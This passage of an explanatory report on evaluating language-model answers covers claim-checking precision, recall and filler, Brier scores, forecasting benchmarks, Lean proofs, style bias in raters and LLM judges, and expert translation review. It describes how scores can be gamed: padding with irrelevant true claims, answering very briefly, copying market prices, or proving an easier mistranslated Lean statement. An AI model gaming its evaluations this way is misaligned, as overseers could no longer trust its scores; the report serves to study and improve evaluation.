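The usual score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. If the software finds four claims in the polished vitamin C answer and evidence for three of them, the answer scores 75%. The plain answer should score 100%. The bold headings and the cheerful "Yes!" don't affect the score because the first step removes them.

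This protection weakens if the checker also receives the rest of the answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,913 claims from models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Three professional annotators judged each claim against web pages from approved sources, and six language models then did the same. LLM-jp-4, a fairly small Japanese model, labelled 54% of claims as supported when it received only the claim, the date and the relevant passage. When it also received the original question and answer, it labelled 93% as supported, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

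Even the best claim checkers make a fair number of mistakes. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that has more than one automated reader check each part of a claim, counts evidence from the same origin only once, and accepts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it. These are sensible precautions against shared bias. The system scored 79.51 out of 100, level with the best published checker, on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of how well checkers judge whether a document supports a claim. The test gives equal weight to accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score about 50, and the system's average error rate across the two kinds is about 20%. On Niwa and colleagues' claims, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were wrong about a quarter of the time when given the source page, though they had to choose among three labels ("supported", "refuted" and "not enough information").

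Automated checkers can also be wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, which compares each claim with ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without knowing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for every claim, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). A low score may therefore reflect the checker's errors more than the model's.

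Many of these false alarms are probably failures of search, because VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one when it finds no evidence for it. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when correct evidence replaced the evidence the system had retrieved. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims, the verdicts were worse with retrieved evidence than with none.

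Niwa and colleagues report more encouraging results, but they tested only whether a model can recognise good evidence once a search has found it. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did almost as well when they had to choose among up to ten pages, which always included the right one, as when they received only the right page. A new version that writes about more obscure subjects could easily lose marks because its claims are harder to look up.

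People could check the claims instead, but Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators. At their average of 11.3 claims per answer, checking one answer would cost about $85, and checking a thousand would cost about $85,000.

### Filler and omissions

A model can score high on precision by saying very little. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the version trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37%, because it usually wrote a single short sentence. It made an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 for the original model.

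To correct for this, some metrics combine precision with a measure of how much the answer says. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision P = S / T

recall R = min(1, S / K)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Suppose K is 20. An answer with a single supported claim has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, scores 0.75.

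The second answer can now improve its score by adding ten true statements unrelated to the question, which gives it 25 supported claims out of 30 and raises its F1 to 0.91. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36 to 46% of the biographies from each version that produced long answers. When they used a language model to filter it out, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests for information. The true fall is probably smaller, since only 55% of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant. The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. They set it to the median number of claims in a pool of models' answers, and a different pool could change F1 by more than 0.1 even if the answers being scored stayed the same.

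Claim checkers also tend to count every claim equally. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. An answer that wrongly says ambulances charge a fee, then correctly explains how to call one and what happens at the hospital, could still score well. All six models were also less accurate at judging the direct answers, which mattered most. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but it judged only 67% of direct answers correctly, compared with 77% of supplementary claims, and three other models did better on direct answers.

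The hardest error to detect is a missing claim. In a study of evidence summaries, Radhika Agrawal, Sadiq Jaffer, Alec Christie and colleagues had four models from 2025 answer 520 questions from people who work in conservation. Each model searched Conservation Evidence, a curated database of studies, and wrote a summary. The team scored about 24,000 statements from these summaries. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Avoid being misled by single metrics when evaluating AI-driven evidence summaries*, recommends that evaluators report three scores separately:

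- *coverage*: how much of the relevant evidence the model found
- *attribution*: whether claims accurately cite their sources
- *faithfulness*: whether those sources back up the claims.

Three different models ranked first, depending on the metric. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the four on faithfulness, with sources supporting over 90% of its statements, but last on coverage. It found about half of the relevant evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 found 65 to 73%. It also ran less than half as many searches as the others and wrote the shortest summaries. When asked about the benefits and harms of prescribed fire in North American forests, it accurately described and correctly cited the effects on amphibians but missed evidence about the effects on young and mature trees, and a forester relying on the summary could not have known that this evidence was missing. For attribution,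 averages hid how much a model's summaries could vary. Some of Kimi K2's summaries gave a source for almost every statement, while others left more than half uncited.

*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found the same imbalance in medicine. It tested models on extracting data from clinical trials for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The data they extracted was mostly right, but they missed key information. Customised prompts raised recall, the share of relevant information extracted, by up to 15%.

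Coverage is therefore worth measuring, but this requires a list of what the answer should include. Agrawal and colleagues had a curated database to compare with. No such list exists for most questions people ask a chatbot, so an evaluator has to find someone who knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

Claim checking mostly tests whether a statement is true, and says little about whether the model was as confident as it should have been. If a model gives probabilities, evaluators can test this with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For N forecasts,

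Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two models forecast whether a parliament will pass a bill by June. One gives a 95% chance and the other gives 60%. If the bill doesn't pass, the first model's penalty is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, two and a half times the second's penalty of (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. If the bill passes, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.16. The 95% forecast's penalty is therefore 0.16 lower than the other's if the bill passes and 0.54 higher if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is lower only if the bill has more than a 77.5% chance of passing.

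A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the true probability of an event is q and the model says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when the model gives the true probability. The second is the uncertainty in the event, which the model cannot remove. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and about 0.27 for a forecast of 95%.

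The Brier score also penalises forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That forecaster scores 0.21, and one who can tell wet days from dry ones will do better.

But these scores evaluate probabilities that ordinary users rarely see. *The Polite Liar* imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so users who take the wording at face value will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. If we treat these assertions as forecasts of 100%, their Brier score is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the model's own probabilities. The paper proposes that models should assert an answer directly only when their confidence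 is above 90%, add a qualification at 60 to 80%, and put the uncertainty first below 60%.

Some of the paper's other examples, such as models making up software libraries and legal citations, have dated. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely fabricate any, though some still do. Of the 50 published findings they retested, 22 had largely disappeared. The argument about wording still applies to any model that is uncertain and doesn't say so, however often it fabricates things. An evaluator could score the wording by translating phrases such as "probably" into probabilities, but a person or a language model would have to do the translating, and readers may understand the same phrase differently.

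### Forecasts and proofs

If a model commits to a probability before an event, such as a vote on a bill, and the evaluator scores it afterwards, writing style can't affect the score. The model also can't have memorised the outcome, because nobody knew it when the model made its forecast.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses this method to compare AI systems with people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability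 than the professionals did. Their average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026, or about 1% less probability, and the latest average of −0.26 corresponds to about 0.3% less.

This is strong evidence, which a rise in win rate could not provide, that the bots' forecasts improved between 2025 and 2026. The best human forecasters still have an edge. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, professionals took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots, so adding worse forecasters did not help.

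A forecasting score may not reflect a model's own skill if the model can copy someone else's forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with elite human "superforecasters", supplies the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued that the gap between the two had probably closed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that, among forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given and none had reliably beaten it. A model that simply repeated the price would therefore have been hard to beat on these questions. Metaculus reduces the problem in its own comparison by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

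Forecasts also take time to resolve, and they cover only questions with a clear outcome. Their scores reflect only the final probability, so a bot that gives a bad reason for a good forecast still gets full credit. A model that has improved at predicting elections may also be no better at explaining a diagnosis.

Mathematical proofs can be checked immediately. In Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, users write both the theorem and its proof in formal code, and a small core program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, however elegant the rest is. This check is about as close to certainty as any measure of valid reasoning can get.

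Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this when translating a conjecture about differences between numbers may write a much easier statement, which a model could then prove correctly without addressing the original problem. Lean also lets users add new axioms or mark gaps in a proof with the word "sorry", so evaluators need to confirm that a finished proof relies on neither. Lean checks only the code, not any English summary the model adds. If the summary overstates the theorem, a reader who can't follow the code has nothing else to rely on.

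## How strongly do human raters and LLM judges reward style?

A proof checker can verify few language model answers, so a person or an LLM judge has to grade the rest. To find out how much style influences these graders, researchers add errors to answers, or change the wording while keeping the claims, and measure how much the ratings change.

### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in six ways: correctly, or with one minor factual error, several minor factual errors, several major factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were hard to miss. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer in about 100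 words and again in about 50, and Wu and Aji edited any that lacked the intended flaws.

The raters included 377 American crowdworkers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Twenty people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji call them experts, but their expertise was mainly in English, so they appear as postgraduates in the table below. The LLM judges were GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model.

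The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess. Elo follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. An answer rated d points above another should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. All the answers in the table are about 100 words long except the one marked "short".

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Postgraduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
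|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Wu and Aji conclude that graders penalise factual errors less than shortness or bad grammar, which is roughly true of the crowdworkers. Their ratings imply that an answer with several major errors would beat a short correct answer 58% of the time and a correct answer of the same length 41% of the time. The difference between their ratings for major errors and bad grammar is too small to matter.

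The conclusion doesn't hold for the postgraduates, who rated answers with major errors well below short answers and answers with bad grammar. Their sample was small, with as few as 28 comparisons for some kinds of answer, but the 216-point gap between bad grammar and major errors is unlikely to be due to chance. The two LLM judges fell in between. Both preferred answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, short correct ones to those with several major errors, and those with several major errors to those with bad grammar.

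A grader can prefer a flawed answer because it missed the flaw or because it noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight. GPT-4 did both. Its written explanations show that it sometimes pointed out major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. When Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone, it reversed two of its earlier preferences, rating the short correct answer (1158) above the one with several minor errors (993), and the one with bad grammar (1018) above the one with major errors (794). Crowdworkers asked only about accuracy still rated short correct answers (963) about the same as short answers with major errors (955), probably because they hadn't checked them.

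All the graders also preferred longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the postgraduates the least. But the instructions for the overall comparison listed level of detail as a criterion, and a 100-word answer usually has more detail than a 50-word one. Some of the apparent bias towards length may therefore come from graders following the instructions.

### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Graders might also miss errors because a confident tone makes an answer sound true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with five models: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, Llama 2 13B and two sizes of Cohere's Command. The models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. The researchers told them to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, then marked the errors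 they saw, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers admit that their own checks may not be entirely neutral, but bias would less easily explain why the two groups disagreed about whether cautious answers had more errors or fewer than why they found different numbers of errors.

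An answer that is more assertive without stronger evidence is worse calibrated, so the crowdworkers in this experiment took a defect as a sign of accuracy.

Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from a different group of crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues point out that the effect could run either way, since good answers may seem more assertive to people. They draw a firmer conclusion from a separate set of 900 texts written by people and four of the models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in these texts, while another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Inconsistent marking may explain part of this difference. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and if the marks are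 noisy, factual errors will seem to matter less than they do.

Hosking and colleagues also included answers to the wrong request, such as a summary of a different article. These answers should have been as factual as the others, and the instructions told raters to judge the facts independently of the request. The crowdworkers still rated them as less factual. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad overall and lowered its factuality score as a result, much like the hypothetical lay raters whose scores for accuracy and clarity rose and fell together.

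Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found similar confusion among evaluators who judged answers from several models over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and grounding in evidence. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers as credible when the answers were fluent and well organised, with plausible citations. But each round changed both the tasks and the scoring form, so the study can't show whether density, fatigue or the new form made evaluators rely more on surface cues.

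### Do LLM judges track knowledge and safety?

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge's preferences with scores on tests that have correct answers. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark in which a judge, normally a version of GPT-4, compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4. They checked how closely its ranking of eight leading models matched the rankings from HELM and LiveBench, two large collections of questions with answer keys. They also compared the ranking from human votes on Arena's website with those two.

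| Correlation with | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Arena-Hard-Auto) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Human voters (Arena) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The two collections correlated at 0.94 with each other, and the LLM judge correlated at 0.81 with the human voters. The claim in the paper's abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong for correlations of 0.40 and 0.51. With eight models, the usual approximation puts the true correlation behind the 0.40 anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.9, so little can be concluded from the judge's apparent inferiority to the voters.

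Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into a test with 152,380 items. They used it to score models before and after training on examples of preferred answers. For one model, Magpie, the win rate with the LLM judge rose from 18.0% to 40.8%. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, and its instruction-following score rose by less than the margin of error. But its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, which the win rate alone would not have revealed.

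To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers had it score style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall quality. Across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. The same judge gave both scores, so its overall preference for an answer may have raised that answer's style score, as seems to have happened when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated factual accuracy.

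Feuer and colleagues got better evidence by altering every answer from the trained version of Magpie in one of four ways and having GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, judge the answers again. The score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, by 8% when they made the answers bland and repetitive, by 63% when they compressed them, and by 96% when they made the tone obnoxious and sarcastic.

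These changes aren't equal in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the planted error affects only one. A judge could also reasonably mark down a sarcastic answer. But the compressed answers were supposed to keep all the factual claims, and it is hard to see why losing some words should lower the score nearly five times as much as getting an important fact wrong.

### Rewriting the same research idea

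The judges in these experiments are older models, and newer ones might be better at ignoring the wording. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with SciStyleBench, a benchmark based on research ideas from 600 conference papers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each idea. Some changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier or framing the idea as part of a grand vision. Others changed the substance by removing support, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few presented a weak idea persuasively.

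The benchmark has three measures.

- The *Style Bias Index* is the average size of the difference between a judge's score for a restyled idea and its score for a plain paraphrase of the same idea. Lower is better. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but this cancels out.)
- The *Substance Recognition Rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the stronger idea a higher score, such as the original over a version with a logical flaw.
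- The *Adversarial Win Rate* is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak idea in persuasive language.

The table gives the results when judges saw only the idea, without any background literature. OpenReviewer and AI-Scientist are models specialised in reviewing research.

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance recognised | Strong plain idea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
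| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 16% | 61% |
| AI-Scientist | 0.478 | 45% | 72% |

Judges don't always favor style. The strong plain idea won 55% of the time, averaged over the four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background reading. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that did terribly, raises the figure to 70%. Ties count as failures. A judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0% on both recognition measures, so 51% isn't equivalent to guessing.

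The same problem can make a judge look unbiased. When OpenReviewer received literature from the idea's general field, its Style Bias Index dropped to 0.078, by far the lowest of the six judges in that setting, but it recognised the stronger idea in none of the pairs. Ji and colleagues rightly insist on reading the three measures together.

Another limitation of the Style Bias Index is that it measures the size of a score change but not its direction. Suppose a judge gives a paraphrased idea 7, a grandiose version 8 and an overconfident version 6. Both restyled versions differ from the paraphrase by one point, so the index is 1, even though the judge rewarded one style and penalized the other. A judge that marked down all hype would also get a high index. The index shows that style affects these judges' scores, but the pairs that set substance against packaging are better evidence of whether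 they reward it.

Some of the rewrites probably changed more than style. Human annotators checked a few hundred pairs and judged that about 93% kept the scientific substance and 90% were equally good. For the version with the most hype, the figures were 87.5% and 82.5%. The overconfident versions also changed how confident the claims were, which a good judge should notice.

Even moderate shifts can matter when the judge is choosing a few winners. Restyling the ideas changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30, so a laboratory that funded the judge's top-ranked ideas might fund different projects depending on who wrote the proposals. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring only raised the strong plain idea's win rate from 55% to 57%. Using a separately trained model to describe each idea's style to the judge raised it to 90%.

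### How often do judges change their minds?

*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases without starting from a preset list. The researchers searched for features that could explain why an LLM judge disagreed with people. Then they took cases where the judge and the people agreed, rewrote the answers to add one of those features, and counted how often the judge reversed its choice.

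According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the search began with 1,830 cases in which the human and model verdicts were unanimously at odds. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list had the largest effect and reversed 28.6% of judges' choices on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, reversed 39.4% of its choices in response to lists. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of choices.

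A reversal is an error only if the rewrite left the answer's quality unchanged. This is plausible for a professional tone, but a comprehensive list may include points missing from the original, and a focus on implementation may add useful instructions. The rates for tone, jargon and narrative are therefore better estimates of the effect of style alone, and they are much lower than the headline figure. Even so, a judge that reverses 15% of its choices because of tone could easily misrank two versions of similar quality.

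Stronger models also seem prone to bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, remained highly susceptible to several. *BiasScope*, presented at a 2026 conference, used a language model to search for new biases and used the results to build a harder test, on which powerful judges were wrong more than half the time. Because the test was designed to expose weaknesses, it shows that they still exist but not how often they cause problems in ordinary use.

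### AI-written sections against expert originals

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which researchers at Meta compared AI writing with the work of human experts. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. An LLM judge then compared the two versions in both orders. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as writers and judges, the AI's version won 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When the judge used a list of criteria that GPT-5.6 had written for the task, the AI's version scored higher every time.

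The researchers think the judges were wrong. They found that the criteria tended to penalise human authors for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes their method for correcting this, which treats the expert's text as the better one and learns new criteria that widen its lead over the model's. This assumption is sensible for well-written papers, but published introductions aren't always well written, and the assumption builds in the conclusion that the original judges were mistaken.

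The human check consisted of only 38 judgements, none of which compared an AI's section with the original. In 18, the researchers read sections written for their own papers, and preferred a model trained on the new criteria to the untrained version 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared short stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. These results suggest that the new criteria improved the model's writing, but they don't show how often experts would have agreed with the original judges about the papers.

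*on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally compares human and model preferences. Its author ranked human paragraphs against a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text 90% of the time, while an LLM judge preferred it 5% of the time. The gap is very large, but it reflects one person's taste, and someone writing about AI slop is probably not a neutral reader. Meta could test its own assumption fairly easily by asking authors from other institutions to compare the original sections with the replacements.

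### Why would graders reward style?

Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters take shortcuts because checking facts is hard work. Raters can judge fluency just by reading an answer, but to find out whether a product has the stated dimensions, they have to look it up. Wu and Aji's results fit this explanation. Their postgraduates spent about two minutes on each comparison and penalised major errors far more heavily than the crowdworkers did. But the postgraduates were also better educated, and neither study varied the time or the reward for finding errors, so neither tested the explanation. It also can't explain why GPT-4 preferred answers whose errors it had already pointed out.

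Another possibility is that people take good writing as a sign of competence. Hosking and colleagues tested this, with mixed results. As they predicted, assertive wording made crowdworkers less likely to notice factual errors. The researchers also expected complex language to make the writer seem knowledgeable and the content seem true, but the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported didn't vary significantly with complexity.

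Citations may work in a similar way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges. A reader who sees a reference may assume that someone has checked the claim.

LLM judges could plausibly have picked up some of these tastes from people, since developers often train models on human preferences. That would explain why the LLM judge and the human voters ranked models so similarly in Feuer and colleagues' comparison. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because bad grammar lowered an answer's score by 711 points with GPT-4 and by only 76 with the crowdworkers. *Auditing the Judge* also found its list of features by examining cases in which judges and people disagreed, so the judges had at least some preferences that the raters didn't share. Feuer and colleagues also mention earlier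 evidence that language models favour the style of their own output, which could help to explain Meta's results.

A direct test of the effect of training on human preferences would have the same model judge the same answers before and after that training. The nearest comparison here comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested both Llama-3.1-8B and OpenReviewer, which is the same model with further training on scientific reviews. When the judge had no background literature, the further training raised the share of strong but plainly presented ideas that won from 1% to 61%. Training can evidently change how much a judge rewards presentation, though this experiment provides little evidence about preference training.

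### When style deserves credit

People may have good reasons to prefer well-written answers. Wu and Aji's ungrammatical answer on stress includes the advice "You can too to connect with others so express your feelings", which a reader has to puzzle out. A clear answer is easier to understand, remember and check. Many readers would also gladly accept an answer that mentions an invented meditation teacher if it gave twice as much good advice, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

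A preference for length can be partly defended in the same way. The short answers in the experiment had half as many words as the long ones, and probably left out things that a stressed person would want to know. Relevant completeness is part of epistemic quality, so it may be right to prefer a long correct answer to a short correct one. But this doesn't justify preferring an answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day to a short list of sound advice.

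It matters, then, which ratings style changes. In SciStyleBench, clarity scores shifted most, by an average of 1.185 points, which is unsurprising because rewriting an idea usually makes it more or less clear. But feasibility scores also shifted, by 0.702 points, even though describing an experiment in grander language doesn't make it easier to carry out. Similarly, readers of the cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study may reasonably find hedging tiresome, but they shouldn't report factual errors that aren't there.

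Style can also be a useful clue to accuracy when a reader has no time to check. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, so crowdworkers would have judged accuracy better if they had trusted complex language a little more. The clue's reliability depends on where the answers come from, and it will fail if developers train models to write impressively regardless of accuracy.

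## What does expert review add, and how reliable is it?

Readers who have no time to check an answer must rely on clues such as how well it is written. Expert reviewers are paid to check it and know enough to notice a wrong dosage or a missing study. Evaluators therefore often treat expert judgements as correct and test lay raters and LLM judges by how closely they match them. This trust is justified in some fields, but in others experts agree with one another surprisingly little, even after training together.

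### How experts review

Experts can make the same blind paired comparisons as lay raters. The method suits almost any kind of work, but it doesn't show how much accuracy, completeness and presentation each influenced their choices.

In rubric scoring, the expert scores several qualities separately, usually on a five-point scale with a description of each level. These scores can show that a new version of a model has become warmer but no more correct, as long as the expert judges the two qualities independently.

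In error marking, the expert highlights each mistake and labels its type and severity, and the evaluator adds up the penalties. This method is well developed in translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) with these penalties:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
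| Major error, such as a mistranslation | 5 |
| Minor imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A passage with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced quotation mark scores 5 + 2 × 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, and lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems.

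An expert who marked the polished vitamin C answer this way would flag the claim about halving colds as a major accuracy error. Bold headings couldn't make up for the penalty, because the scheme only takes points away. But a very short answer would also score well, as it does with claim checkers. Translators can at least spot an omission by comparing a translation with the original text.

### Professional translators and the crowd

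Freitag and colleagues ran the first large comparison of professional error marking with cheaper human ratings. They used news translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition for translation systems, and chose ten sets from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones. Six professionals for each language pair marked the errors, and three of them marked each passage. They saw the translations in random order and didn't know the source of each one.

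The table shows how six of the ten German translations ranked under four methods.

| Translation | Official competition score | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The two middle columns best show the effect of expertise because the crowd and the professionals used the same scale, although the professionals rated each passage three times and the crowd only once. Unlike the crowd, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. For Chinese, the crowd's favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. When a separate group of professionals marked errors instead of using the scale, the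 ranking hardly changed. The choice of raters therefore seems to have mattered more than the rating method, at least for ranking whole systems.

Human P is an existing translation that linguists reworded as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. That can't fully explain why it came last in the competition, since researchers and translators provided the official German scores. But these raters scored fewer than half of the passages, and a different set for each system, so some of the official ranking may be noise. For Chinese, where crowdworkers did provide the official scores, the ranking correlated negatively with the professionals' error marking.

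These findings fit earlier ones. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did, and made few corrections when given the chance.

Error marking also showed what was wrong with each system. Among the seven machine systems translating into German, eTranslation had the lowest penalty for fluency but only the fourth lowest for accuracy. Tohoku was the most accurate and second on fluency. A reader judging by fluency alone would have preferred eTranslation, even though its accuracy penalty was 27% higher than Tohoku's. Human translators added material that wasn't in the original more often than the machines did, and Freitag and colleagues suspect they did so to make the text read better.

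Automated metrics agreed with the professionals better than the official human scores did. The metrics' average correlation was 0.88 with error marking and 0.54 with the official scores for German, and 0.55 and 0.32 for Chinese. But these results hold only for ranking machine systems against one another. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with error marking fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German, because their scores did not reflect that the human translations were better.

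The professionals differed in strictness. Among those marking translations from Chinese, the harshest gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50. This had little effect on the ranking, because each rater marked all ten translations of the same documents and was equally harsh on all of them. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) puts agreement between pairs of raters in this study at about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, which is moderate but better than simpler rating methods achieved. Averaging over many passages compensates for the remaining disagreement. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

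### Two panels rate the same summaries

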